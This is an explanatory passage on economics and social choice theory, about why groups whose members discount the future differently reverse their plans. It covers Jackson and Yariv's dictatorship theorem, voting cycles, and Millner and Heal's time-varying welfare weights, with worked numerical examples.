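# Why groups with different discount rates make inconsistent plans over time

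## Why can a group reverse its plans when none of its members would?

Many decisions have costs and benefits spread over time, such as how much a couple saves, how much profit a firm's partners invest rather than pay out, and whether a government builds a power station that is expensive to build but cheap to run. Economists call these intertemporal choices and usually analyse them with the discounted utility model, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1937. In this model, a person receives some utility in each period (a number for how good that period is for her). She multiplies it by a discount factor between 0 and 1, once for every period she has to wait. With a factor of 0.8, ten units of utility are worth 10 to her today, 8 if they come next period and 6.4 if they come the period after. A higher factor means more patience. Some economists use a discount rate per period, r, instead, where the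 factor equals 1/(1 + r). A factor of 0.8 corresponds to a rate of 25%, and a factor of 0.5 to a rate of 100%.

People who differ in patience, and so have different discount factors, often have to decide together. When they do, the group can make a plan and later drop it, even though nothing unexpected has happened and no member has changed her mind.

### One person with a constant discount factor

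*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, 2011) gives an example with two people, Constantine, who has a discount factor of 0.5, and Patience, who has one of 0.8. Each can take 10 units of utility now or 15 units one period later. Constantine values the later reward at 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 and takes the 10, while Patience values it at 0.8 × 15 = 12 and waits.

If both rewards are moved one period later, the choice is between 10 units next period and 15 units the period after. Constantine values these at 5 and 3.75 and still wants the earlier reward. Patience values them at 8 and 9.6 and still wants the later one.

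A person who applies the same discount factor δ to every period of delay (exponential discounting) chooses between x units after t periods and y units after t + 1 periods by comparing δᵗx with δᵗ⁺¹y. The δᵗ cancels, leaving x against δy, so for any pair of rewards, the delay t does not affect the choice. If this person plans on Monday to pass up a smaller reward on Tuesday for a larger one on Wednesday, they will still want to wait when Tuesday comes.

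Real people's preferences are often less steady than Constantine's and Patience's. *Consume Now or Later?* (Adams, Cherchye and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow but, at the same time, prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Economists call this pattern present bias. People with present bias choose the smaller, sooner reward when it is immediate, but the larger, later one when both are in the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always means to save for retirement but spends the money on another trivial indulgence each time the chance to save comes. Jackson and Yariv deliberately give their members steady preferences, because if steady people run into trouble as a group, unsteady people will too.

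### Adding two people together

A planner who acts for both members must combine their two rankings of plans into one. The most common method is utilitarian aggregation, which values a plan at w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the members' discounted utilities from the plan and w₁ and w₂ are their welfare weights. A weight can represent the share of the population that has a given discount factor, or how much the planner favours one member over another.

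Suppose that Constantine and Patience live in one household and have a common stream, meaning that both live through the same sequence of outcomes. They get the same utility from each outcome and differ only in how patient they are. Each has a weight of 1.

When the choice is between 10 units now and 15 units a period later, the planner adds the two members' discounted values and gets 10 + 10 = 20 for the immediate reward and 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 for the delayed one, so the pair takes the 10. When both rewards are one period further off, the sums are 5 + 8 = 13 for the earlier reward and 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35 for the later one, so the pair prefers to wait.

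If each period is one day, the household plans on Monday to give up 10 units on Tuesday to get 15 units on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the 10 units are available immediately. The planner recalculates with the same weights, values the 10 units at 20 and the 15 units at 19.5, and takes the 10 units.

A group can reverse its plans because its members' stakes in a choice shrink at different rates the further away the choice is. On Tuesday, Constantine would lose 2.5 units by waiting (10 less 7.5) and Patience would gain 2 (12 less 10), so Constantine has more at stake and prevails. On Monday, when the choice is still a day away, Constantine discounts his loss by half, to 1.25, and Patience discounts her gain by only a fifth, to 1.6, so she prevails. The group therefore plans on Monday to wait and reverses that plan on Tuesday, although neither member's preference has changed.

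In their slides *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2012) give each member a weight of one half. This halves the sums, to 10 against 9.75 and 6.5 against 6.675, and changes no choice. The weights need not be equal for the pair to reverse itself, but they affect which choices reverse. If Patience has a weight of w and Constantine one of 1 − w, the pair waits for an immediate choice when 2w exceeds 2.5(1 − w), which requires w above about 0.56. For a choice one period off, it waits when 1.6w exceeds 1.25(1 − w), which requires w above about 0.44. The pair therefore plans one period ahead to wait, then takes the 10, only if w is between about 0.44 and 0.56. If w is lower but above zero, the pair still reverses itself over 10 and 15, but only when it plans further ahead. With w = 0.4, it takes the 10 when the choice is immediate or one period off, but two periods off the sums are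 4.06 for the 10 and about 4.20 for the 15, so it plans to wait. If w is above about 0.56, the pair waits for the 15 at every delay, though it reverses itself over other rewards as long as Constantine has some weight.

### The group's discount factor rises with delay

One can read a discount factor for the group off these sums. It is the ratio between what the group gives to a unit of utility after t + 1 periods and what it gives to a unit after t periods:

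(w₁δ₁ᵗ⁺¹ + w₂δ₂ᵗ⁺¹) / (w₁δ₁ᵗ + w₂δ₂ᵗ)

This ratio, the group's discount factor, is a weighted average of the two members' own factors. Each member's share in the average is wᵢδᵢᵗ, her welfare weight times the concern she has left after t periods of discounting, divided by the sum of that quantity over both members. At t = 0 there has been no discounting, so Constantine and Patience count equally and the group's factor is the plain average, 0.65. After one period, 0.5 of Constantine's concern is left and 0.8 of Patience's. Her share is then 0.8/1.3, about 62%, and the group's factor is 0.89/1.3, about 0.685.

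| Step | Constantine's share | Patience's share | Group's discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| now to period 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.650 |
| period 1 to 2 | 38% | 62% | 0.685 |
| period 2 to 3 | 28% | 72% | 0.716 |
| period 3 to 4 | 20% | 80% | 0.741 |
| period 9 to 10 | 1% | 99% | 0.796 |

For the group, giving up 10 units to get 15 a period later is worthwhile only if its factor for that period is above 10/15, or about 0.667. In the table, the factor is below this for the first period and above it for the second. Given the table's factors, if the later reward is between 12.5 and about 15.4 units, the pair takes the 10 units when they are immediate but plans to wait when the choice is far enough off. If the later reward is larger, the pair waits even when the 10 units are immediate. If it is 12.5 units or smaller, the pair does not wait at any delay, because its factor never exceeds Patience's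 0.8.

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv prove that any group is present-biased if all its members get the same utility from each outcome and at least two members with different discount factors have positive weight. As a choice moves further into the future, the group's ranking can switch from the earlier reward to the later one, but never the reverse, and its discount factor rises towards that of the most patient member with positive weight.

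If a large population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight its members put on utility t periods away is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and behavioural economists have used to describe impulsive individuals. The group's discount factor is 1/2 for the first period, 2/3 for the second and 3/4 for the third, though each member's is constant. Jackson and Yariv warn that a researcher who estimates time preferences from the average behaviour of a mixed population may therefore conclude that people are present-biased when none of them is.

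The formula holds only if the members share a common consumption stream. If they consume separately, the planner also has to decide who gets what and when, and the group's discount rate then depends on that division too.

### Who faces the problem

Couples are the obvious example of a group whose members may discount the future differently. Jackson and Yariv point out that women live longer than men in most of the world and tend to marry men somewhat older than themselves. They cite Martin Browning's estimate, from Canadian data, that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50% longer than his, so the two probably value savings differently. Legislators who represent different districts, company directors of different ages, and communities that share a forest or a fishery are in a similar position. Jackson and Yariv also extend the idea to a single person with several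 competing motives. An artificial agent that adds up the discounted rewards of several users is in the same position as a human planner, because the arithmetic is the same.

Jackson and Yariv trace this question for governments to Marglin (1963) and Feldstein (1964), who both noted how hard it is to derive a single discount rate, the same for all dates, for a planner whose citizens have different rates. Feldstein's *The Social Time Preference Discount Rate in Cost Benefit Analysis* dealt with public investment, such as the choice between nuclear and conventional power or between electric and diesel railways. In such cases, one option costs more at the start but less to run. A government whose discount factor rises with delay could approve a plan to build the capital-heavy option in ten years, then cancel it when payment is due.

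In *Discounting under Disagreement*, Heal and Millner (2013) reject the idea that a government should simply use the correct rate. They treat a person's discount rate as a basic ethical judgement, and think that calling someone else's rate incorrect is much like calling a preference for whisky over wine incorrect. In their view, no rate in the population has a privileged status, and each should play some part in public decisions. The dispute after the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, shows that experts do disagree and that the recommendations depended largely on the rate chosen, but it doesn't settle whether every rate is legitimate. Someone who believes that one rate is right for public decisions does not need to combine different rates, though she still has to persuade everyone else.

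### Time consistency and its neighbours

Writers on this subject use a few technical terms in different ways. Millner and Heal (2018) define them most clearly in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*.

A person or group is *time-consistent* if the plan they prefer today is still the one they prefer tomorrow, provided that today goes as planned. Patience is time-consistent, because on Monday she prefers 15 units on Wednesday to 10 on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she still does. The household is not, because it reverses its ranking of these two options between Monday and Tuesday.

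*Stationarity* concerns rankings made at a single date. Putting the same outcome in front of two streams, which delays each by one period, should not change their ranking. On Monday the household prefers 10 units on Monday to 15 on Tuesday. With an empty day in front of each, it prefers, still on Monday, 15 units on Wednesday to 10 on Tuesday, so it is not stationary.

*Time invariance* requires a group to rank future streams the same way on every date, with delays counted from that date. The household satisfies this because its planner uses the same weights every day. On Monday it prefers 10 units at once to 15 a day later, and on Tuesday it still prefers 10 units that day to 15 on Wednesday. A person whose discount factor drops from 0.8 to 0.5 on her birthday violates time invariance, even though her preferences are stationary on any given day.

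Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, an observation that Millner and Heal credit to Yoram Halevy. Suppose that a group is stationary and time-invariant, and that on Monday it prefers 15 on Wednesday to 10 on Tuesday. By stationarity, on Monday it also prefers 15 on Tuesday to 10 on Monday. By time invariance, on Tuesday it then prefers 15 on Wednesday to 10 on Tuesday, as it did on Monday. The same argument applies if it prefers the 10, so the group is time-consistent. A group that is not stationary therefore cannot be both time-invariant and time-consistent.

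Much of the confusion in the literature comes from how time consistency is defined. Jackson and Yariv use "time consistency" to mean a condition that, as Millner and Heal show, combines stationarity with time invariance. Adams and colleagues likewise require that someone who prefers X on one date to Y some days later should still prefer X if both rewards are moved by the same number of days. These definitions are equivalent for one person with a constant discount factor, but not for a group. Millner and Heal use this difference to argue that a group can keep to its plans if its welfare weights change with the date in the right way.

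*Unanimity*, also known as the Pareto condition, means that if every member prefers one plan to another, so does the group. Constantine and Patience both prefer 10 units now to 12 units next period (he values the 12 at 6, she at 9.6), so a household that respects unanimity takes the 10. Unanimity doesn't settle the choice between 10 now and 15 next period, because they disagree about it. A *dictatorship* is a group whose ranking of plans always matches one member's. If the household did whatever Patience wanted, it would choose to wait for the 15 on both Monday and Tuesday and would never reverse itself. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), the published version of their paper, Jackson and Yariv prove that a group that respects unanimity and whose members have different discount factors can be time-consistent, as they define it, only if it is a dictatorship.

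## When must a consistent group copy one member?

Constantine and Patience's household reverses its plans because its planner adds up the members' discounted utilities with fixed weights. She could instead judge each plan by whichever member is worse off under it, subtract a penalty for inequality, or average the two discount factors and apply the average to every delay. Jackson and Yariv's theorem covers all of these methods.

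### The theorem

In the 2011 version of their paper, Jackson and Yariv consider a group with a finite number of members who share a common stream of consumption. In each period, all members consume the same amount, between 0 and 1. Member i has a discount factor δᵢ strictly between 0 and 1 and a utility function uᵢ for the amount consumed in each period. The utility functions may differ, but each must be increasing and twice continuously differentiable, which rules out jumps and kinks. Member i values a stream at uᵢ(c₀) + δᵢuᵢ(c₁) + δᵢ²uᵢ(c₂) and so on.

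The members can consume different things. The stream can be a ministry's yearly budget, for example, as long as each member can predict what she will get from a budget of a given size.

The group has a collective utility function, a rule that uses the members' preferences to give every stream a number. Jackson and Yariv put two conditions on it. The first, unanimity, requires the group to rank one stream at least as high as another whenever every member does.

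The second condition, which they call time consistency, combines stationarity, independence and, implicitly, time invariance. Independence means that if two streams have the same outcomes over some stretch of periods, replacing those outcomes with a different set, the same for both streams, never changes their ranking. A group would violate independence if its choice between 5 units then 8 and 7 units then 6 depended on the amount that both streams provide in the third period.

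Jackson and Yariv prove that if a collective utility function meets both conditions and is twice continuously differentiable, it must be a discounted sum, u(c₀) + δᵢu(c₁) + δᵢ²u(c₂) and so on, where δᵢ is the discount factor of an actual member. If no two members have the same factor, u is also that member's own utility function, up to a change of scale and zero point, so the group always ranks streams as she does. Pakhnin's (2021) survey, *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, quotes the published article, in which such groups "ignore the preferences of all but one agent", or all but several agents with identical preferences. Jackson and Yariv state in a conference abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, that the conclusion holds even when all members have the same utility function and differ only in patience.

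If everyone in a group has the same discount factor, the planner can average their utility functions and apply that factor. The group's choices are then consistent, respect unanimity and give weight to every member. If only some members share a factor, the group can adopt it and average those members' utility functions, but it still ignores everyone with a different factor.

In social choice theory, a dictator is usually a person whose preferences prevail whatever the others want. Jackson and Yariv instead take the members' preferences as fixed and call a member a dictator if the group's ranking matches that member's. Pakhnin gives the example of a rule that always follows the member with the median discount factor. This rule is dictatorial in Jackson and Yariv's sense, although a different person could be decisive if the members' preferences changed. Maximising the utility of the worse-off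 member can also produce a dictator. Constantine and Patience get the same utility from each outcome and he discounts more heavily, so as long as no outcome has negative utility, his discounted total is never above hers. A planner who maximises the lower total therefore always does what Constantine wants.

### A short proof with lotteries

The theorem is easier to prove if the group also has to rank lotteries, such as a 60% chance of one stream and a 40% chance of another. Assume that the members and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible stream's utility multiplied by its probability.

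In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group of this kind respects unanimity, its utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, the members are all indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on its members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries in any proportion averages each member's expected utilities in that proportion, and the group's as well. Only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, has this property, and unanimity rules out negative weights. Harsanyi's argument relies on expected utility throughout, but *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends his theorem without assuming it for either individuals or society.

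Harsanyi's theorem doesn't involve time, but it gives the group fixed weights wᵢ, which we can scale to add up to 1. Suppose an outcome gives each member one unit of utility in the period when it occurs, and we measure its value relative to an outcome that gives none. For the group, the outcome is worth 1 if it occurs now and m = ∑wᵢδᵢ, the weighted average of the members' discount factors, if it occurs next period. If it occurs two periods from now, it is worth ∑wᵢδᵢ², the weighted average of the squared factors.

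The group is indifferent between a unit next period and a chance m of a unit now. Now delay both options by one period. By stationarity, the group must be indifferent between a unit in period 2 and a chance m of a unit in period 1. That chance is worth m × m, so the average of the squares must equal the square of the average:

Σ wᵢδᵢ² = m²

The difference between the two sides is the variance of the discount factors, Σ wᵢ(δᵢ − m)². None of its terms can be negative, so it is zero only if every member with a positive weight has the factor m. If no two members have the same factor, only one member can have a positive weight, and the group copies her.

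With equal weights, Constantine and Patience have an average discount factor of 0.65. Their household prefers a 67% chance of a unit now to a certain unit next period, because 0.67 is more than 0.65. If both options move one period later, the household prefers the certain unit, which is worth 0.445, the average of their squared factors, 0.25 and 0.64. The 67% chance is worth about 0.436 (0.67 × 0.65). The preference reverses because the average of the squared factors is greater than the square of the average factor, 0.4225.

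The proof also works when members have different tastes. If the outcome gives member i a utility of uᵢ rather than 1, each weight wᵢ becomes wᵢuᵢ and the rest of the argument is the same.

### Why the conflict needs three dates

With only two periods, the group has a single discount factor, from period 0 to period 1, so its discounting can't be inconsistent over time. Jackson and Yariv point out that the group can then use the average of its members' factors. All members want more consumption in each period, so they can disagree only about giving up some now for more later. If both Constantine and Patience would make such a trade, a planner whose factor lies between theirs would too.

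The average discount factor also works over any number of periods if each stream contains just one reward. A household that applied 0.65 to each period of delay would prefer 10 units to 15 units a period later whether the choice was immediate or a year away, so it would not reverse itself. It would also never overrule a unanimous preference about single rewards.

A planner who uses the average runs into a problem when an offer affects three periods. Suppose the household can gain 41 units of utility now and 100 units two periods from now by giving up 130 units next period.

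| | Now (+41) | Next period (−130) | Period after (+100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine, factor 0.5 | 41 | −65 | 25 | 1 |
| Patience, factor 0.8 | 41 | −104 | 64 | 1 |
| Planner, factor 0.65 | 41 | −84.5 | 42.25 | −1.25 |

Constantine accepts because he discounts the loss by half. Patience counts most of the loss, but she accepts because the 100 units at the end are still worth 64 to her. The planner turns down a deal that both members want, which violates unanimity. The planner can respect unanimity by going back to adding up the two members' utilities, but then she is present-biased.

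### The proof without lotteries

The proof in the 2011 version of Jackson and Yariv's paper uses only streams without uncertainty. Instead of Harsanyi's theorem, it relies on a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which gives the conditions that make a ranking of streams equivalent to discounted utility. Independence makes the value of a stream a sum of separate contributions from each period. Stationarity means that streams keep the same ranking when they all start a period later, so each period's contribution function must be the previous period's multiplied by a constant. With some further conditions, such as continuity, the value of a stream becomes u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + .... Jackson and Yariv's time consistency provides both independence and stationarity, so a consistent group must have a single discount factor δ and a single utility function u.

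The converse of Koopmans's result also holds, so anyone with discounted utility is time-consistent in this sense. Each member therefore has the property that the theorem requires of the group.

The next step is to show that δ must belong to one of the members. Suppose it does not. Begin with a stream that gives the same amount x in every period, add a small amount ε now, take away 2ε/δ next period and add ε/δ² the period after. To a close approximation, the change is worth this much to member i:

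ε uᵢ′(x) (1 − δᵢ/δ)²

Here uᵢ′(x) is her marginal utility, the extra utility she gets from a little more consumption. Because of the square, the expression is positive whether she is more or less patient than the group. The change is worth nothing to the group, so making the first-period gain slightly smaller leaves the group worse off while every member is still better off, which contradicts unanimity. The offer of 41, −130 and 100 is an example with δ = 0.65. The exact recipe gives 42.25, −130 and 100, and taking 1.25 off the first number makes the planner refuse.

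The group must also share the utility function of the member whose discount factor it has. Suppose it has Patience's discount factor but not her tastes. Then there must be two levels of consumption, x and y, between which she and the group would trade at different rates. Jackson and Yariv add a small trade in the fourth and fifth periods that gives up some consumption at level y to get more at level x, at a rate that benefits Patience but not the group. They put the three-period change before it, which makes almost no difference to Patience or the group but benefits everybody else by more than the later trade could harm them. Every member then prefers the new plan but the group prefers the old one, so unanimity fails again. This construction uses five periods, and Jackson and Yariv think that three might be enough.

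A group may also keep the sum over periods but use any series of discount weights, not just the powers of a single factor. If the members and the group share a utility function that can take any real value, unanimity again implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, which is Harsanyi's conclusion without lotteries. Such a group either copies one member or is present-biased. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory study, most of the people who chose for others were present-biased.

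### When members consume separately

Some consumption is shared, such as a home or a climate, and some is private, such as dinner. When consumption is private, the planner chooses a separate consumption stream for each member and can give one member more without changing anything for the others. *The aggregation of preferences* (Zuber 2011) studies what private consumption requires of a group that respects the Pareto condition.

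Zuber also required time consistency, meaning that the group keeps to its plans, and history independence, meaning that the group's ranking of future consumption does not depend on what its members have already consumed. He proved that a group can have both only if each member's utility is additive over time and the group's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities.

An example shows why additivity matters. Suppose that Patience enjoys a holiday next year less if she has had one this year. The group must follow her preference when a choice affects only her, so its ranking today of next year's options depends on whether she goes away this year. When next year comes, the group must either ignore the past and risk dropping today's plan, or take the past into account and give up history independence.

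A concern for equality causes a similar problem. A planner who wants the members' lifetime totals to be close will favour whoever has had less so far, so her preferences about the future depend on the past. She can avoid this only by using a linear combination of the members' utilities, which gives an extra unit of utility for Constantine the same weight however much he has already had.

Zuber's conditions so far allow different discount rates. If the group must also be stationary, all members need the same constant rate. Suppose the planner weights Constantine and Patience equally and can give either 10 units of utility to him or 9 to her. If the units are available today, the planner gives 10 to Constantine. If they are available tomorrow, today's planner values his 10 at 5 and her 9 at 7.2, and so plans to give 9 to Patience. In general, the planner weights the two members' utility in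 the ratio w₁ to w₂ for today and w₁δ₁ to w₂δ₂ for tomorrow. These ratios are the same only if δ₁ = δ₂.

With private consumption, two periods are enough to produce the conflict, and the argument needs no lotteries. A planner who gave Patience no weight would be stationary, but she would be indifferent to giving Patience an extra unit even if Constantine lost nothing. Zuber (2011), in *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?*, reaches the same conclusion in a model where people live for several periods. Stationarity and the Pareto principle are compatible only if individual preferences are additive over time, everyone has the same constant discount rate and the planner is utilitarian. Zuber thinks real people's preferences are unlikely to meet such conditions.

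Jackson and Yariv say that their theorem implies a version of Zuber's, but not the reverse. Common streams are private streams in which everyone gets the same, so a group that is consistent over all private streams is also consistent over common ones. By Jackson and Yariv's theorem, the group's ranking of common streams must then rest on a single discount factor, which is impossible if members with different factors all have positive weight. Zuber's theorem does not imply theirs, because its proof can use streams that change one member's consumption and leave the others' alone, and a community that shares a climate or a fishery has no such streams.

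### Voting

A group that votes may have no collective utility function, so the dictatorship theorem does not apply to it. Unlike a sum of utilities, a vote between two streams gives the same result however far in the future they are, because no member's ranking of them depends on that distance. But the results of several votes may contradict one another.

Suppose that Rush, who has a discount factor of 0.2, moves in with Constantine and Patience. The three vote on three-period consumption streams, and each person's utility in a period equals the amount consumed. The streams come from an example by Jackson and Yariv that uses discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, but they also work for these less extreme members. The table shows what each stream is worth to each person.

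| | Level (10, 10, 10) | Dip (11, 4, 16) | Early (12, 4, 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush, factor 0.2 | 12.40 | 12.44 | 13.32 |
| Constantine, factor 0.5 | 17.50 | 17.00 | 17.25 |
| Patience, factor 0.8 | 24.40 | 24.44 | 23.52 |

Rush and Patience vote for Dip over Level, Rush and Constantine vote for Early over Dip, and Constantine and Patience vote for Level over Early, so the household's votes form a cycle. Rush cares mainly about consumption now and Patience about the total, while Constantine dislikes the low middle period. Each pair therefore outvotes the third member on one choice. The outcome depends on which vote comes last, so whoever sets the agenda can decide it.

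Boylan and McKelvey showed in 1995 that the member with the median discount factor does not get his way, unlike the median voter in many elections about a single quantity such as a tax rate, because patient and impatient voters can join forces against him. Pakhnin illustrates this with three people who use up a shared stock over three periods and whose utility is the logarithm of consumption. If our three members share a stock of 175 units, Constantine's favourite plan is to consume 100, 50 and 25. Rush and Patience outvote him in favour of 101, 48 and 26, because Rush likes the extra unit at the start and Patience likes the extra unit at the end.

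Any plan other than Constantine's favourite can be defeated, because he would like to move some consumption between two neighbouring periods. If he wants it earlier, Rush agrees, and if he wants it later, Patience agrees, so a small change in that direction gets two votes.

Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting produces cycles whenever a group has at least three members, all with the same utility function, and no majority shares a discount factor. Their proof sorts the members by patience into three blocks, any two of which form a majority. If there are as many periods as different discount factors, a change to a stream can be designed to give each member any chosen small gain or loss. Jackson and Yariv design three changes, each of which lowers the utility of one block's members by some amount and raises everyone else's by half as much. A majority supports each change, but making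 all three returns the group to the original stream.

In their slides, Jackson and Yariv extend the result beyond majority voting to any voting rule that never sides with one member when all the others have the opposite ranking. If the members share a utility function with diminishing returns, every such rule produces cycles for some combinations of discount factors.

Groups can avoid cycles by voting on fewer options. According to Pakhnin, Beck suggested in 1978 that each member nominate a plan and the group vote only on those plans. In the example with 175 units, Rush would nominate about 141, 28 and 6, and Patience about 72, 57 and 46. Constantine's plan beats both, because Rush prefers it to Patience's plan and Patience prefers it to Rush's. The group then follows Constantine, its median member, who is its dictator in Jackson and Yariv's sense. This works only if nobody is allowed to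 propose 101, 48 and 26.

### Disagreement about probabilities

A similar problem arises in groups whose members disagree about how likely events are. Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that a group cannot in general combine its members' different probabilities into one set and still respect unanimity. Jackson and Yariv compare the two problems by treating periods as if they were states of the world. Multiplying a member's discount weights by 1 − δ makes them add up to 1, as probabilities do. Constantine's weights become 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and Patience's become 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, as if the two disagreed about which period will be the one that matters.

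The similarity between the two theorems is useful, but neither implies the other. Jackson and Yariv explain that Mongin's result would need something like continuous time, whereas theirs concerns separate periods. They also say that their proof uses different techniques.

Mongin blamed the difficulty with probabilities on what he called spurious unanimity. Two friends may both want to bet on a match, for example, because they disagree about who will win. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) describes how differences in beliefs and in utilities can cancel out, so that everyone prefers the same option for incompatible reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), Mongin objects that the Pareto principle treats such cases the same as those in which people also agree on their reasons. In 2004, Gilboa and colleagues proposed applying the principle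 only when everyone has the same beliefs about the relevant events.

The household's offer of 41, −130 and 100 raises a similar doubt. Constantine and Patience both accept it, but he values the middle loss at 65 and the final gain at 25, while she values them at 104 and 64. They agree only on the total. A planner who thinks such agreement should not bind her can refuse the offer and apply a discount factor of 0.65 at every date, which makes her consistent without copying either of them.

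## Can a group stay consistent if its members' weights change over time?

Constantine and Patience's planner gives them equal weights on Monday and again on Tuesday. Jackson and Yariv's theorem likewise assumes that the group uses the same ranking of future streams on every date. Millner and Heal show that if the planner instead changes the weights from day to day in the right way, the household never reverses a plan, and both members' preferences still count.

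### The assumption behind the impossibility

The argument starts from the result that time invariance and time consistency together imply stationarity. Halevy (2015) proved this for single dated payments in *Time Consistency*, and Millner and Heal extend it to whole streams. Suppose the household had both properties. By time invariance, its preference on Monday for 10 units at once over 15 a day later would also hold on Tuesday. By time consistency, it would already prefer on Monday to receive 10 units on Tuesday rather than 15 on Wednesday. Delaying both rewards by a day would therefore leave Monday's ranking unchanged, as stationarity requires.

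A planner who gives weight to two members with different discount factors cannot be stationary, so she must choose whether to give up time invariance or time consistency. Jackson and Yariv's model does not include this choice because its preferences are not indexed by date or past consumption. They say in a footnote that their condition resembles the ordinary idea of keeping to a plan when a group evaluates streams the same way in each period. Millner and Heal object that a reader cannot tell from this footnote that the whole result depends on that assumption. Koopmans, whose axioms Jackson and Yariv use in their proof, had been careful about this point in 1964, when he and his co-authors wrote that their postulates concerned "only one ordering, namely that guiding decisions to be taken in the present".

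Time invariance is easy to overlook because it seems harmless. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity, yet Halevy showed that time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity. People often violate time invariance. Halevy asked 117 students how much they would need to be paid to wait a week for $100, both when the $100 was immediate and when it was four weeks away. Four weeks later he asked again about an immediate $100. Sixty-four students violated time invariance, or 50 if one ignores differences of a dollar. Fifteen were time-consistent but not stationary, which testing on a single day could not have shown. Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash on one of the two dates and that others did not fully trust him to pay later.

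### Deriving the weights

Suppose that on day t the planner compares two plans that provide the same outcome a on that day and then continue with stream c or stream c′. Let Uᵢ(c) be member i's discounted utility from c, counted from the day on which c begins. With weights wᵢ(t), the planner values the first plan at

Σ wᵢ(t) [uᵢ(a) + δᵢUᵢ(c)]

The uᵢ(a) terms are the same for both plans, so they cancel, and the planner ranks the two continuations by Σ wᵢ(t)δᵢUᵢ(c). On day t + 1, a is in the past and she ranks them by Σ wᵢ(t + 1)Uᵢ(c). She is sure to reach the same ranking on both days if each member's new weight is proportional to the old weight times that member's discount factor. Applying this rule every day from day 0 gives

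wᵢ(t) = wᵢ(0)δᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0)δⱼᵗ

where the denominator only makes the weights add up to 1. A planner, or an artificial agent, that uses the formula has to remember the starting weights and the date. Time invariance needs constant weights instead. The two requirements conflict unless every member with positive weight has the same discount factor.

Millner and Heal state that a non-dictatorial group of this kind is time-consistent if and only if its weights follow the formula. Wei Ma (2023), in a correction published under the same title as their article, gives an example showing that the formula is not necessary, though it is sufficient. If a third member had exactly Constantine's preferences, the planner could move weight between the two of them every day without changing any ranking, because only their combined weight matters. The group could then stay consistent without its weights following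 the formula. The formula is necessary if all the members have different discount rates, as in a couple with two different discount factors.

Constantine and Patience each start on Monday with a weight of one half. For Tuesday, the planner multiplies his weight by 0.5 and hers by 0.8, which gives 0.25 and 0.4, or 38% and 62% after rescaling. The table shows the result of offering the household the same choice on each day.

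| Day of the choice | Constantine's weight | Patience's weight | 10 units that day | 15 units the day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50% | 50% | 10 | 9.75 |
| Tuesday | 38% | 62% | 10 | 10.27 |
| Wednesday | 28% | 72% | 10 | 10.74 |
| Thursday | 20% | 80% | 10 | 11.12 |

On Monday the household planned to pass up 10 units on Tuesday for 15 on Wednesday. On Tuesday it values the 15 units at 10.27, so it sticks to the plan. On Monday it valued the two rewards at 6.5 and 6.675, and dividing both by 0.65 gives Tuesday's values of 10 and 10.27. The members disagree as much as before, and Constantine still wants the 10 units, but he now has too little weight to get them.

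The group's discount factor also shows how shifting the weights fixes the inconsistency. On Monday, the factor is 0.65 between Monday and Tuesday and about 0.685 between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the weights stay constant, the factor between Tuesday and Wednesday drops to 0.65 when Tuesday comes, and the plan fails. If the weights shift, it stays at about 0.685.

The formula can also result from an efficient agreement among the members. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, models a group that pools its capital, decides in each period how much to save, and divides the rest among its members. He treats next period's weights as part of the planning problem. Every efficient plan follows the same rule, in which a member's weight next period equals her present weight times her discount factor, divided by the weighted average of everyone's factors. An efficient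 plan made on day 0 maximises a weighted sum of utilities counted from day 0, in which member i's utility on day t has weight wᵢ(0)δᵢᵗ. Members who keep to the plan therefore act as if the weights had shifted. Members of Alcalá's group consume privately, so the result does not depend on a common stream. In both settings, weight keeps moving towards the most patient member.

### What remains of the dictatorship theorem

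Jackson and Yariv's theorem still holds for any group that uses the same ranking on every date. If a group gives up the fixed ranking, its choices can change even when nothing but the date has changed. In the table, the household takes 10 units over 15 on Monday but refuses the same offer on Tuesday.

The household is also still present-biased on any single day, however the planner sets the next day's weights. Someone would therefore have to question the household on both Monday and Tuesday to tell whether it keeps to its plan.

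Later writers disagree about what Millner and Heal showed. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) reports their actual conclusion, that a planner can escape the impossibility if she only has to be time-consistent. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) cites them, together with Jackson and Yariv, for the claim that rules which respect unanimity and diverse discount rates are generically time-inconsistent, which Millner and Heal set out to refute. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) describes linear aggregation and time consistency as incompatible without mentioning time invariance. That is true of a weighted sum with constant weights, but not of one whose weights follow the formula.

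### Two readings of the shifting weights

Whether Constantine counts for less on Tuesday than on Monday, which may seem unfair, depends on how one measures his welfare. Millner and Heal distinguish two measures.

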